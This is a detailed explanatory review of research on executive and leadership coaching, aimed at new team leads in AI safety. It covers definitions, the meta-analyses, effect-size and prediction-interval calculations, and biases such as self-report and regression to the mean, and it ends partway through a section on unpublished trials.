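# Executive and Leadership Coaching: The Evidence and Its Use Among AI Safety Researchers

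## What is executive coaching, and how is its effect measured?

Executive coaching is a series of one-to-one conversations in which an independent coach helps a manager or founder work towards goals the client has chosen. Companies, charities and government departments buy it, often for someone who has just moved into a bigger job. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is short of senior researchers, so many people in it take charge of a team for the first time or found an organisation, and their employer or funder offers to pay for a coach. The coaching takes perhaps ten hours of meetings, plus some thought between them. Experiments can test whether it makes someone a better lead, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what coaches do and how researchers measure the effect.

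### What counts as coaching

The International Coaching Federation (ICF), the largest association of coaches, defines coaching in *What is Coaching?* (2025) as "partnering with clients in a thought-provoking and creative process", which would also cover much teaching and some friendships. For their review, *What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, de Haan and Nilsson (2023) needed a narrower definition to decide which experiments to include. They define coaching as a series of one-to-one conversations in which an independent coach supports a healthy adult, the coachee, who works on his or her own, mostly work-related goals. They therefore excluded more than 100 randomised trials of health coaching, because the coaches in those trials instructed patients.

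The labels for coaching at work overlap. *Coaching as a Developmental Intervention in Organisations* (Grover and Furnham, 2016) uses "business coaching" for anyone at work, "executive coaching" for senior people, and "leadership coaching" where the aim is to lead better. Strictly speaking, a first-time team lead needs leadership coaching, but few people keep the terms separate.

Mentoring is the practice most similar to coaching. A mentor has usually done a similar job and passes on advice and experience. A coach, as the US government's personnel office described the role in 2018, never gives specific advice (*Government Executive*, 2018). A management trainer teaches a body of knowledge, whereas a coach starts from whatever the coachee brings. Therapy treats distress and dysfunction, often with roots in the past, and may last for years.

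For *Coaching Practices and Prospects*, a review for a Californian foundation that was paying for a lot of coaching, Ryan (2009) interviewed coaches and the charity directors they worked with. In practice, almost every coach made exceptions to the rule against advice. One, who had been trained never to advise, said, "But in working with new leaders, I'm going to give help." Most interviewees also thought that dealing with personal matters was the essence of the work. A coach may therefore give a new team lead advice, and a trial of "coaching" may well have tested coaching with some mentoring.

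Coaching by one's own manager is also different, even when the manager asks the same questions and listens as patiently. The University of Bristol's *The differences between managing, mentoring and coaching* points out that the line manager sets the agenda, considers the team's wider aims, and holds meetings that the employee cannot decline. De Haan and Nilsson expected manager-coaches to have a larger effect because a manager's influence continues after the session ends. Their review still includes four studies in which the coach was the coachee's manager or instructor (a driving instructor in two of them), and they recalculated their average without them.

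A coach can also do part of a manager's job. Ryan describes a second-tier manager at a charity whose coach gave him the steady attention and guidance one would expect from a director, which his own director had no interest in providing. The coaching was a cheap and apparently good substitute. A trial among people who already have attentive managers could easily miss this benefit.

### The course of an engagement

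At their first meeting, the coach and coachee agree on how long the work will last, how often they will meet, and what stays private. Privacy has limits, and the US personnel office's *Coaching in the Federal Government FAQs* lists exceptions such as fraud, threats of harm and breaches of a security clearance.

When an employer pays for coaching, it often joins the first conversation, where all three parties agree on the goals. The employer then follows progress without hearing what the coach and coachee discuss. Founders usually have no third party in this role. One coach told Ryan about a charity director, a client of two and a half years, who could not read a financial statement. The coach doubted that the director had the skills for the job, but had no relationship with her board and did not know whether to keep supporting her. A founder who wants this kind of check has to arrange it,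 for instance by asking a board member to help set the goals.

Ryan cites two coaches who recommend setting measurable goals, usually three, that describe specific behaviour. One such goal would be to "hold a fortnightly meeting with every member of the team", whereas "become a better leader" would be too vague. Some coaches begin with 360-degree feedback, in which the coachee's subordinates, peers and superiors rate his or her behaviour on a questionnaire. The ratings can be used to set goals (a lead may learn that colleagues find her evasive in disagreements), and a second round at the end gives some idea of whether anything changed.

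The sessions then normally continue for six months, according to the US Defense Department's list of coaching FAQs (2025). They last 30 to 60 minutes and take place every two to four weeks, which makes about six to thirteen sessions. In the trials that de Haan and Nilsson reviewed, the average was seven and the range was one to sixteen. In one case, a director complained to his coach about a board member who was vague and did not follow through on commitments. The coach asked whether the director was willing to look at his own vagueness. The director came to see that he had been signalling that vagueness was acceptable, and could go back and state his views more plainly.

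Grover and Furnham cite a survey of 140 coaches, of whom 132 reported that the focus of an engagement had changed along the way. This is probably good for the coachee, but it makes it harder to compare results with the original plan. Engagements commonly end with a review, which may involve the employer again and repeat the 360-degree ratings. Grover and Furnham also cite an older estimate that six months of coaching in an organisation cost $15,000 to $75,000, not counting the coachee's time.

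### An industry without a licence

*Coaching Industry Continues Global Growth With $5.34 Billion USD Revenue* (ICF, 2025) estimates that there are 122,974 coaches worldwide, based on a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of more than 10,000 people in 127 countries. The revenue in the title is annual and is 17% above the 2023 estimate. Of these coaches, 54% specialise in leadership and executive work. Many also consult (57%) or mentor (49%), which fits what Ryan heard. The ICF gave the growth in coaches since 2023 as 15% in that release and 13% in a later one (2026). The 13% figure is right, because the earlier count in its *Global Coaching Study* was 109,200. The ICF commissioned these estimates and, as a trade association, has an interest in showing that the trade is large and growing, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

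Almost anyone can become a coach. *Training Journal* notes that no UK body sets compulsory training or certification standards for coaches. In the United States, *Sunrise Review Life Coaching* (2024), by Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR), reported that no state required a licence for life coaching. Among about 220 Utah coaches who advertised online, OPLR found more than 100 titles, from "executive coach" to "soul-sourced consultant". It advised against licensing because it could not define where coaching begins and ends. It also rejected a voluntary register, because bad coaches could then advertise themselves as registered with the state. ProPublica (2025) reported that a new Utah law tightens the rule that only licensed therapists may treat mental illness, but still lets anyone use the title "coach".

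The ICF offers voluntary credentials that require between 60 and 200 hours of coaching education, depending on the level. Newcomb (2026), in *Leadership Rising*, puts the number of active credential-holders at about 60,000, roughly half the number of coaches the ICF counts. Because coaches don't need a licence, buyers have more reason than usual to ask about measured results.

### From a better rating to an effect

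Suppose a new lead has six months of coaching, and her team rates her higher at the end than at the start. Coaching may have raised her ratings, but so may six months of practice or a project that happened to go well. Employers also tend to bring in a coach when a leader is going through a difficult period, and her ratings might have recovered anyway because most such periods end.

To account for this, researchers use a control group of people in the same position who aren't coached during the study, and measure both groups on the same dates. Often the control group is a waiting list, whose members get their coaching after the last measurement. Practice and luck affect both groups, so any extra improvement in the coached group may be due to coaching.

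A difference between the coached and uncoached groups can be evidence of coaching's effect only if the groups were alike to begin with. An employer who picks the coachees may choose the most promising people, or the ones in most trouble, and either choice distorts the comparison. A randomised controlled trial assigns coaching at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Employers do not like giving up this decision. De Haan and Nilsson mention two trials, one with new managers at a retailer and one with German technology founders, that began with proper randomisation but lost it because of organisational pressure and drop-outs. New managers and technology founders are close to the people we would most like to know about.

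When groups are small, one can still end up with better managers by chance. Researchers therefore usually measure everyone before the coaching starts (the pre-test) and again afterwards (the post-test), and compare how much each group changed.

Coaching trials measure three kinds of outcome. Self-reported outcomes, such as progress on goals, stress and confidence, come from the coachee. Observed outcomes come from other people, such as subordinates who fill in a 360-degree questionnaire or experts who assess a recorded consultation. Objective outcomes come from tests and records; trials have used medical-school admission scores and whether job-seekers found work. Self-reports are the easiest to inflate, because coachees know that they had a coach and have usually put effort into the coaching. They are also the cheapest to collect, and about half of the randomised trials rely on them. Good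 objective measures are scarce for a research lead. Papers and resignations take years to accumulate and depend on much besides the lead, so the team's ratings are the most useful evidence that a trial of ordinary length can gather.

### The effect size, with an example

One trial may use a five-point rating and another a stress scale that runs to 40. To compare them, researchers express each result in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. De Haan and Nilsson used this formula:

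d = C × [(change in coached group) − (change in control group)] / pre-test standard deviation

C = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and the standard deviation is pooled from both groups' pre-test scores. Pre-test scores are safer to use because coaching might change the spread of scores as well as the average. The factor C reduces the effect size slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. The corrected measure is usually called Hedges' g.

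In a hypothetical trial, 20 new team leads receive coaching and 20 do not, and their teams rate them from one to five. The coached leads' average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.8, while the others' rises from 3.4 to 3.6. The standard deviation of the ratings at the start is 0.5.

- The coached group gained 0.4 and the control group 0.2, a difference of 0.2.
- Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.40.
- C is 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1), or 0.98.
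- So d is about 0.39.

Without the control group, the coached leads' whole gain of 0.4 would have looked like the effect of coaching, and d would have been about 0.8, twice as large. Any evaluation that only compares clients before and after coaching has this problem.

With an effect of 0.39, the ratings of coached and uncoached leads would overlap by about 85%, assuming both groups' ratings follow the usual bell curve. About 65% of the coached leads would score above the average uncoached lead, compared with 50% if coaching had no effect. A randomly chosen coached lead would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen uncoached lead about 61% of the time. De Haan and Nilsson repeat a well-known comparison according to which an effect of 0.5 is visible to the naked eye, like the difference in height between 14- and 18-year-olds. That is true of group averages, but at either 0.39 or 0.5, nobody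 could tell from a single lead's rating whether that person had had a coach.

The size of the effect also depends on the standard deviation used to calculate it. If the leads in the example had been more alike at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same gain of 0.2 points would have produced an effect of 0.78. *Morris (2008)*, a page in the documentation for The metafor Package, a statistics program, has a real case from research on training. In a study with nine people per group, the same scores give an effect of 1.20 with the pooled standard deviation and 1.81 when each group's change is divided by that group's own standard deviation.

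Chance can also strongly affect the result of a trial of 40 people. The same page gives a formula for this uncertainty, which depends on how closely people's first and second scores correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about −0.23 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit, or a small loss. With about 50 people in each group, the interval around an observed effect of this size would just exclude zero. Four fifths of the trials that de Haan and Nilsson found had well under 100 people in total.

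### Pooling trials, and two kinds of interval

Single trials are small, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their effect sizes and gives more weight to the more precise trials. In de Haan and Nilsson's analysis of 39 samples, the weights ranged from 0.4% to 4.3%. They used one result from each sample. If a trial had a main outcome, they used that. Otherwise they preferred objective or observed measures to self-reported ones, and they chose at random when no other criterion decided.

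The trials differ in who was coached, what the coaches did and what the researchers measured, so there is little reason to expect them to share one true effect. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by treating each trial as having its own true effect. It estimates the average of these effects and how much they vary.

That leads to two intervals, which readers often confuse. The confidence interval covers plausible values for the average effect, while the prediction interval covers where the true effect of a new, similar study would be expected to fall. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. On a questionnaire where lower scores mean a better quality of life, the programmes improved scores by 7.39 points on average, with a confidence interval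 from 4.47 to 10.30, so the average benefit is hardly in doubt. The prediction interval, however, runs from an improvement of 19.95 points to a worsening of 5.18. Siemens and colleagues calculate that about 65% of comparable studies would have a true benefit large enough to matter to patients, and about 3% would have a harm of that size.

The formulas show where the difference comes from:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

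prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average effect, τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, and t is a multiplier close to 2. De Haan and Nilsson's average effect of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.07, and τ² is 0.14. Their confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.74, and their prediction interval is −0.19 to 1.38. More trials would shrink the standard error but not the real differences between settings. With a thousand trials and the same τ², the prediction interval would still be about −0.14 to 1.32.

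The estimate of τ² is itself uncertain, as Siemens and colleagues warn it will be when data are limited. De Haan and Nilsson could only place it between 0.02 and 0.47. At 0.02, the prediction interval would be roughly 0.27 to 0.91, and coaching would help in nearly every programme. At 0.47, the interval would be about −0.80 to 1.98, and a sizeable minority of programmes would have no effect or do harm. People usually quote the confidence interval, but it would not help a funder choose between these two cases.

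Both intervals describe group averages. A new lead who joins a programme with a true effect of 0.59 may still gain much more than that, or nothing.

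## What do the meta-analyses of coaching find?

Since 2014, researchers have published at least eight meta-analyses of coaching at work. All conclude that coaching helps on average, with overall effects between 0.36 and 0.59 standard deviations. Some included only randomised trials. Others also included quasi-experiments, which have a control group but don't assign people to it at random, and before-and-after studies, which measure the same people twice and have no control group.

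Theeboom, Beersma and van Vianen (2014) pooled 18 studies and found average effects from 0.43 for coping to 0.74 for goal-directed self-regulation, which is roughly how well people set goals and work towards them. Sonesh, Coultas and colleagues (2015) pooled 24 studies. Jones, Woods and Guillaume (2016) pooled 17 and found an average effect of 0.36 overall, 0.28 for skills and 1.24 for the results of an individual's work. Burt and Talati (2017) were the first to accept only randomised trials. They pooled 11 and found an average effect of 0.42.

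*The effectiveness of workplace coaching* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2021) summarised these four reviews, then pooled 20 studies in which an external coach used a stated psychological method, and found an average effect of 0.51. It also quotes a figure of 0.32 from Sonesh and colleagues, but that figure covers only the relationship between coach and coachee, so it can't be compared with the overall effects.

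Three more meta-analyses followed in 2023. Nicolau, Candel and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics*, looked for trials of external coaches working with managers and found an average effect of 0.43. Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Workplace coaching*, searched for papers published after 2014 and did not require a control group. They found 11 studies, including one of coaching for 15 researchers, and dropped a study of police officers because its effect was 3.52. The rest averaged 0.44. De Haan and Nilsson assembled the largest collection of studies.

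| Meta-analysis | Studies | Designs admitted | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theeboom and colleagues (2014) | 18 | Randomised, quasi-experimental, before-and-after | 0.43 to 0.74, depending on the outcome |
| Sonesh and colleagues (2015) | 24 | Randomised, quasi-experimental, before-and-after | 0.32, for the coaching relationship only |
| Jones and colleagues (2016) | 17 | Randomised, quasi-experimental, before-and-after | 0.36 (90% interval: 0.16 to 0.50) |
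| Burt and Talati (2017) | 11 | Randomised only | 0.42 |
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | 20 | With a control group, or before-and-after | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.66) |
| Nicolau and colleagues (2023) | 20 | Randomised in principle, but some were not | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) |
| Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2023) | 11, one later dropped | Control group not required | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.57) |
| de Haan and Nilsson (2023) | 36, with 39 samples | Randomised only | 0.59 (0.45 to 0.74) |

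### The largest pool of randomised trials

De Haan and Nilsson included more than three times as many randomised trials as Burt and Talati. Their database search returned 463 sources but only 20 trials, and they found another 17 in reference lists. They excluded one because its authors could no longer supply the data, which left 36 trials with 39 separate samples and 2,528 people. The average effect of 0.59 is somewhat below the roughly 0.73 they cite for psychotherapy.

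The average effect is clearly above zero, but the prediction interval of −0.19 to 1.38 includes zero, so a new programme might not help. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that de Haan and Nilsson estimated, about 6% of programmes like these would do nothing or do harm. Another 9% would have a benefit below 0.2, which researchers usually call small, and about 59% would have an effect of at least 0.5. If the spread is at the top of its plausible range, about 20% would do nothing or do harm.

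De Haan and Nilsson had expected the whole interval to lie above zero, which they would have taken as a strong indication that coaching works. When they left out the four trials in which the coach was also the coachee's manager or instructor, the average stayed at 0.59 and the interval narrowed to between −0.07 and 1.26, so it still narrowly included zero.

Other reviewers got similar results. Nicolau and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.05 to 0.92. Jones and colleagues gave only an 80% interval, from −0.16 to 0.97, and a 95% interval would be at least one and a half times as wide. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues are the exception, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.69, but they calculated it after removing the police study. That study had the most unusual result, so removing it was bound to narrow the interval. Including it raised the share of variation they attributed to real differences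 between studies from 20% to 91%.

Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what researchers measured rather than in how good the coaching was. In one trial, driving instructors coached people who drove for work, and the effect on insurance claims, mileage and driving convictions was 0.04. In another, the effect of coaching on senior managers' progress towards their goals was 1.60. The drivers might also have reported good progress on their goals if researchers had asked. A programme with an effect near zero in this pool may therefore have helped people in ways its trial didn't measure.

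The weights are also odd. The trial with the most influence on the average, at 4.3%, had 15 managers in each group, while a trial with 120 nurses has a weight of only 1.0%. The nurses' trial has a standard error of 0.73, rather than the 0.24 or so expected for its size, possibly because de Haan and Nilsson had to convert its effect from a correlation. More ordinary weights would probably change the average of 0.59 by only a few hundredths, so the weights matter mainly to readers who want to know which trials the average depends on.

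### Who the trials coached

The estimated coaching effect of 0.59 is based on a pool of people, most of whom were in quite different situations from a manager with an executive coach.

Students are the largest group, with 13 samples and 716 people. They include high-school students coached by their teachers, psychology undergraduates coached by fellow undergraduates, and business-school students who had experienced executive coaches. Employees come next, with 11 samples and 580 people. Leaders make up seven samples and 343 people, and adults from the general population make up five samples. In two trials, driving instructors coached learners in one and people who drove for work in the other. These trials had 535 participants in total, more than all the leader samples combined. De Haan and Nilsson left the driving trials out of their comparisons between groups because the coaches were mainly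 instructors, but kept them in the headline average, which would be 0.63 without them.

In three small trials, with 54 people in total, surgeons coached trainees in keyhole surgery, weight-loss surgery or suturing. In the trial with the largest effect of all, 2.41, middle managers coached nurses in life-support skills. De Haan and Nilsson excluded health coaching because its coaches instruct patients, but a surgeon who teaches someone to stitch a wound seems to be instructing just as much. The trials may well be good evidence that individual tuition improves practical skills, but they are weak evidence that coaching would help a research lead deal with a disagreement in her team.

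The trials with students do not appear to be masking a failure of coaching among working adults. The average effect is 0.56 for students, 0.67 for employees, 0.84 for general adults and 0.54 for leaders, though the estimate for leaders is very uncertain. Statistical tests found no significant differences between these groups, but with so few samples in each, they could have missed a fairly large one.

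The share of women in a sample made more difference. In the 33 samples with the necessary data, the effect was about 0.07 higher for each additional 10 percentage points of women. Taken literally, this means a programme with only women would have an effect 0.35 higher than one with equal numbers of women and men. But this compares samples, and those with many women may differ in other ways, such as occupation or the outcome measured. De Haan and Nilsson also warn that one large trial with only female coachees may have skewed the result. Researchers would have to compare women and men within the same programmes to find out whether women benefit more.

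### Effects on goals, skills, well-being and confidence

De Haan and Nilsson sorted outcomes into four topics. They use "preparedness" to mean how ready people feel for their work. It includes self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do particular things) and psychological capital (a combination of confidence, hope, optimism and resilience). The last column below applies the prediction-interval formula from the previous section to their figures.

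| Topic | Samples | People | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Approximate prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress on goals | 10 | 563 | 0.82 (0.46 to 1.19) | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| Professional skills and performance | 13 | 533 | 0.67 (0.33 to 1.02) | −0.5 to 1.8 |
| Well-being | 15 | 788 | 0.61 (0.37 to 0.86) | −0.3 to 1.5 |
| Preparedness | 9 | 510 | 0.42 (0.15 to 0.70) | −0.4 to 1.3 |

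On average, coaching had a clear benefit for every topic, and the differences between topics were not statistically significant. Even for goals, the prediction interval included zero. So knowing what a programme is meant to improve doesn't make its success much easier to predict.

Goals nevertheless come out on top in other reviews as well. Theeboom and colleagues had their highest average for goal-directed self-regulation, and Wang and colleagues found 1.29 for goal attainment. The corresponding figure from Nicolau and colleagues is 1.32. (In their text it appears as 0.32, but that must be a misprint, because the confidence interval in their table runs from 0.63 to 2.00.)

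These very large effects rest on few studies. The 1.32 comes from three samples with 155 people. The studies behind the 1.29 include three led by one researcher, Grant, with effects of 1.38, 1.61 and 2.06. When Wang and colleagues left out the largest of these, the average fell to 1.13. Another study in their pool, of Dutch managers, found an effect of only 0.09.

We have good reason to expect a large effect on goal attainment, because the coachee picks a few goals, spends the sessions on them, and then reports her progress. A general questionnaire about stress or leadership mostly covers things that never came up in the sessions. Progress on goals is therefore a sensible measure of whether coaching did what the coachee wanted. But the coachee nearly always judges that progress herself, and an employer may care more about whether the goals were worth pursuing.

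The figures for skills are harder to interpret. The skills trials that de Haan and Nilsson pooled covered suturing, life support and oncologists' consultations with patients, as well as managers' leadership. Their average effect was 0.67, more than twice the 0.28 that Jones and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues found an effect on performance of 0.30 when coachees rated it and 0.24 when others did. They write in their abstract that the effect was greater when others did the rating, but it was slightly smaller in their figures, and the difference is well within chance.

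Reviewers also disagree about well-being. De Haan and Nilsson found an average effect of 0.61, while Wang and colleagues found 0.28. For self-efficacy, Wang and colleagues found the larger effect, 0.59 compared with 0.31 in Nicolau and colleagues. Goals consistently rank first, but the order of the other outcomes changes from one review to the next, so the ranking isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose coaching over another kind of support.

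### Why the averages differ

The usual explanation is study design, because a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of coaching from anything else that changed in the meantime. Theeboom and colleagues found larger effects in before-and-after studies than in those with a comparison group. Jones and colleagues looked for the same difference and didn't find it, but they had only 17 studies.

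Wang and colleagues' average includes uncontrolled results. For studies with a single group, they divided the change in scores by the standard deviation at the start, without subtracting the change in a control group. They treated two studies by MacKie the same way, although both had a waiting-list group. Because the two groups in each study were not equivalent, they pooled both groups' scores from before coaching and did the same with the scores from after it. This avoids an unfair comparison between groups, but it also removes the only protection against crediting coaching with improvement that would have happened anyway.

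However, study design cannot explain why some meta-analyses found larger average effects than others. Jones and colleagues included studies of every design and found the smallest overall effect. De Haan and Nilsson found the largest, although they included only randomised trials, partly because they thought earlier reviewers had overstated the benefit.

The meta-analyses differ in large part because the reviewers took different results from the same trials. Grant, Curtayne and Burton (2009) randomised 41 senior managers and measured several outcomes. Wang and colleagues calculate effects of 1.61 for progress on goals, 0.41 for mental health and 0.47 for well-being at work. De Haan and Nilsson wanted one result per sample and entered 1.60, evidently the one for goals. Nicolau and colleagues averaged all the outcomes and entered 0.61 for the same trial.

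The two meta-analyses also give different effect sizes for a trial of a ten-week programme for people who wanted to change aspects of their personality. De Haan and Nilsson use 0.95. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues use 0.30, the average across 18 personality measures, from anxiety to warmth.

Both methods are defensible. If a coachee wants to become more organised, it seems wrong to rate the coaching lower because she has not become more gregarious. But de Haan and Nilsson began with whatever the original researchers had presented as the main outcome, and researchers who have seen their data may be inclined to present their best result as the main one. Averaging all the outcomes avoids this problem, though it includes outcomes that nobody expected to change.

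De Haan and Nilsson's review shares nine trials with that of Nicolau and colleagues, and it gives a higher figure for six of them, about the same for one and a lower figure for two. So the gap between 0.59 and 0.43 comes at least partly from how the two reviews summarised the results of the same trials. The higher figure is closer to the effect on what a trial set out to change, and the lower one is closer to the effect on everything it measured.

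### Eight reviews of overlapping trials

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues note that their result agrees with two earlier meta-analyses, and infer that "it is safe to conclude that coaching is an effective workplace intervention". Agreement among the eight reviews would be stronger evidence if each had used different trials, but at least six of the 11 studies that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found also appear in another review in the table.

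Several meta-analyses include the same trials, so they count the same people more than once. For example, a trial by Williams and Lowman (2018), which tested two kinds of coaching with managers, contributes effects of 0.46 and 0.70 to de Haan and Nilsson's average, 0.57 to Nicolau and colleagues' average, and 0.32 and 0.53 to Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' average. The two trials by Grant and colleagues with the very large effects on goals are also in three of the reviews. If a shared trial is flawed, the flaw affects every average that includes it, so the averages can agree even if the trial is flawed.

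Nicolau and colleagues included 11 studies that de Haan and Nilsson did not, and these are the closest we have to an independent check. Their effects range from about zero to 1.50, with a median of 0.40. This is encouraging because the studies were of managers with external coaches, and none found that coaching did harm on average. But they are weaker than the label "randomised" suggests. Two of them, Evers and colleagues (2006) and Smither and colleagues (2003), have "quasi-experimental" in their titles, and Wang and colleagues describe MacKie's groups as non-equivalent.

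The study by Smither and colleagues is also by far the largest, with 1,229 people. Nicolau and colleagues list its effect as 0.35, but the confidence interval they give runs from −0.67 to 0.69, which only fits an effect of about 0.01. The 0.35 looks like the standard error, printed one column too far to the left.

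## How much of the measured benefit could be bias?

Pooling trials reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct flaws that most of the trials share. Coachees usually judge their own progress, everyone knows who had a coach, and disappointing results may go unpublished. Most of these flaws inflate the measured benefit, though some could reduce it.

### Coachees' ratings and other people's

Coachees have usually put effort into the coaching and may not want to let down a coach they like, so they may report progress even if little has changed. Grover and Furnham reviewed 52 studies of coaching in organisations, of which 40 used self-reports (20 of them exclusively) and only three had objective data.

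De Haan and Nilsson calculated separate averages for each source of results:

| Source of the result | Samples | People | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coachees themselves | 27 | 1,516 | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.78) |
| Colleagues or assessors | 8 | 387 | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.43) |
| Tests and records | 8 | 331 | 0.89 (0.25 to 1.53) |

The gap between 0.62 and 0.29 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Grover and Furnham describe a meta-analysis of six studies by De Meuse and colleagues (2009) that found a wider gap. The effect size was 1.27 when coachees rated their own skills or performance and 0.50 when others rated them.

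Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what coachees and colleagues were asked. Self-reports often cover goals and well-being, while colleagues mostly rate behaviour at work. For performance alone, Wang et al.'s averages were small and nearly the same from both sources, so coachees may not be exaggerating their performance much. But in that case, even coachees report only a modest improvement in performance, and the 0.62 mostly reflects other outcomes.

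Studies are more informative when both coachees and their colleagues rate the coachees. O'Connor and Cavanagh (2013), whose study Grover and Furnham describe, coached 20 people in one organisation and asked them and their colleagues about the quality of their interactions. The coachees thought their communication had improved, but their colleagues found it more negative than before. However, the coachees' leadership ratings from others went up. O'Connor and Cavanagh suggest that new habits may come across badly at first. This is plausible, but with 20 coachees the negative result could also be due to chance.

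*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 114 leaders, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The human coaching consisted of four weekly one-hour sessions. Afterwards, the leaders with human coaches rated their progress on two goals 0.63 and 0.75 standard deviations higher than the waiting list did. Line managers rated the progress of 81 leaders on the same goals, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the leaders' own (0.18 and 0.29). The published comparison of the groups uses only the leaders' ratings, so we don't know whether managers thought the coached leaders had made more progress.

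Defenders of coaching have two good replies. First, De Haan and Nilsson point out that the benefit is still statistically significant when people other than the person coached judge it. Second, colleagues' ratings are noisy because each colleague sees only part of a lead's work. This noise increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the measured effect size. If only 60% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between leads, a measured effect of 0.29 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.37.

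The effects that colleagues and assessors reported are also fairly consistent. Their prediction interval for a new programme is about 0.0 to 0.6, much narrower than the interval for all outcomes together. Eight small samples can't give a precise interval, but this one excludes the very large successes and clear failures in the full pool.

The 0.89 for tests and records is weak evidence that coaching works even better when nobody's opinion is involved, because the figure depends heavily on which trials are counted. De Haan and Nilsson themselves think that the nurses' trial of life-support skills, with its effect of 2.41, skewed it. The figure also leaves out the two trials with driving instructors, which used tests and records and found effects of only 0.04 and 0.37. It is therefore of little use to someone choosing a coach for a research lead.

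### Coachees who become harder on themselves

Self-reports can also understate a benefit. Suppose a new lead rates her listening at four out of five before coaching. During coaching she notices how often she interrupts people, and she starts doing it less. Afterward she rates herself 3.5, because she now has a better idea of what good listening involves. Psychologists call this response shift. A control group does not correct for it, because only the coached people have changed their standards.

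Researchers can try to get coachees to apply the same standard to their present and former selves by asking them to rate both at the end of the coaching. But a coachee who wants to report progress can then easily do so by giving her former self a low rating. Sixteen of the studies in Grover and Furnham's review collected data only after the coaching, so they had no earlier ratings to check such memories against.

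Response shift may well affect questionnaires about skills, which is another reason to ask colleagues for ratings. But it lowers self-ratings, so it can't explain why self-ratings show larger effects than colleagues' ratings do.

### People who seek coaching at a low point

The recovery that often follows a difficult period can look like an effect of coaching. Part of a poor rating is bad luck, such as a failed project or a colleague in a bad mood, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat itself. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For someone whose circumstances have not changed, the expected second score is:

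expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between people's first and second scores. Suppose a company's team leads average 3.5 out of five in their ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and r is 0.6 for ratings six months apart. The company hires coaches for a group of leads rated 2.8.

- Without any help, their expected next rating is 3.5 + 0.6 × (2.8 − 3.5), or 3.08.
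- That is a gain of 0.28 points.
- Dividing by 0.5 gives an apparent effect of 0.56.

Coaching that did nothing would therefore appear to have an effect close to the 0.59 that de Haan and Nilsson found. If the company had instead chosen its top performers, with ratings of 4.2, their ratings would have fallen to 3.92, and the same coaching would have appeared harmful.

Regression to the mean can't explain the 0.59. In a randomised trial, people who applied at a low point end up in both groups, and both groups recover. It does affect evaluations without a control group, and only 24 of the 52 studies in Grover and Furnham's review had a control group.

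Motivation causes a similar problem. In the trial by de Haan and colleagues, the leaders' level of hope at the start accounted for about 13% of the variation in progress on their first goal. This figure covers all 114 leaders, including those on the waiting list, so hopeful people may make more progress with or without a coach, although the researchers see hope as a sign of readiness for coaching. An evaluation that compared volunteers for coaching with everyone else would include hopeful people's extra progress in the measured benefit of coaching.

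Randomisation also deals with this, but only among the people who took part. The leaders in the trial had all volunteered, so the results may overstate the benefit for a lead whose employer strongly pressures her to see a coach.

### What matching can fix

Researchers who can't randomise often match instead. They use people's characteristics to estimate how likely each was to receive coaching, then pair coached and uncoached people with similar chances. Mowat, Haar and Forsyth (2025) did this in *The impact of formal workplace coaching on employee outcomes*, using a survey of 601 employees in New Zealand. They counted employees as coached if their own supervisor had held at least one individual meeting with them in the past six months to discuss or improve their performance, which is a generous definition of coaching.

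Matching left 206 people in each group, with similar ages, genders, education and time in the job. The coached group found their work more meaningful (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations) and reported doing more for colleagues (0.30) and for the organisation (0.47) beyond what their jobs required. They were about as likely as the uncoached group to think of leaving or to slack off.

Mowat and colleagues write that matching mimics random assignment. It does for the four characteristics they matched on, which helps because the groups had differed in age, education and time in the job. But it can't balance factors the researchers didn't measure, and the most obvious one that might have differed between the groups is the supervisor.

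Suppose half of all supervisors are attentive and hold these meetings with 80% of their staff, while the inattentive half hold them with 40%. Two thirds of the coached employees then have an attentive supervisor, compared with a quarter of the others. If having an attentive supervisor makes work 0.8 standard deviations more meaningful, the coached group will score about 0.33 standard deviations higher even if the meetings have no effect. Mowat and colleagues found almost exactly this difference. They also surveyed everyone only once, so they could not match people on how meaningful they had found their work beforehand, which would have helped more than matching on age.

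Studies of business results face the same difficulty. *Coaching as a Driver of Business Performance*, a review of 51 studies, reports that no cumulative picture of coaching's effect on performance had yet emerged. Grover and Furnham found only one study that linked coaching to firm growth. A growing firm can more easily afford a coach, and an ambitious founder is more likely to want one. Researchers can match firms on size, industry and past growth, but would struggle to match founders on ambition.

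### Trials that nobody published

In a small trial, only a large effect is statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, the effect must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If journals accepted only significant results, every published trial of this size would report an effect at least that large, even if coaching did very little.

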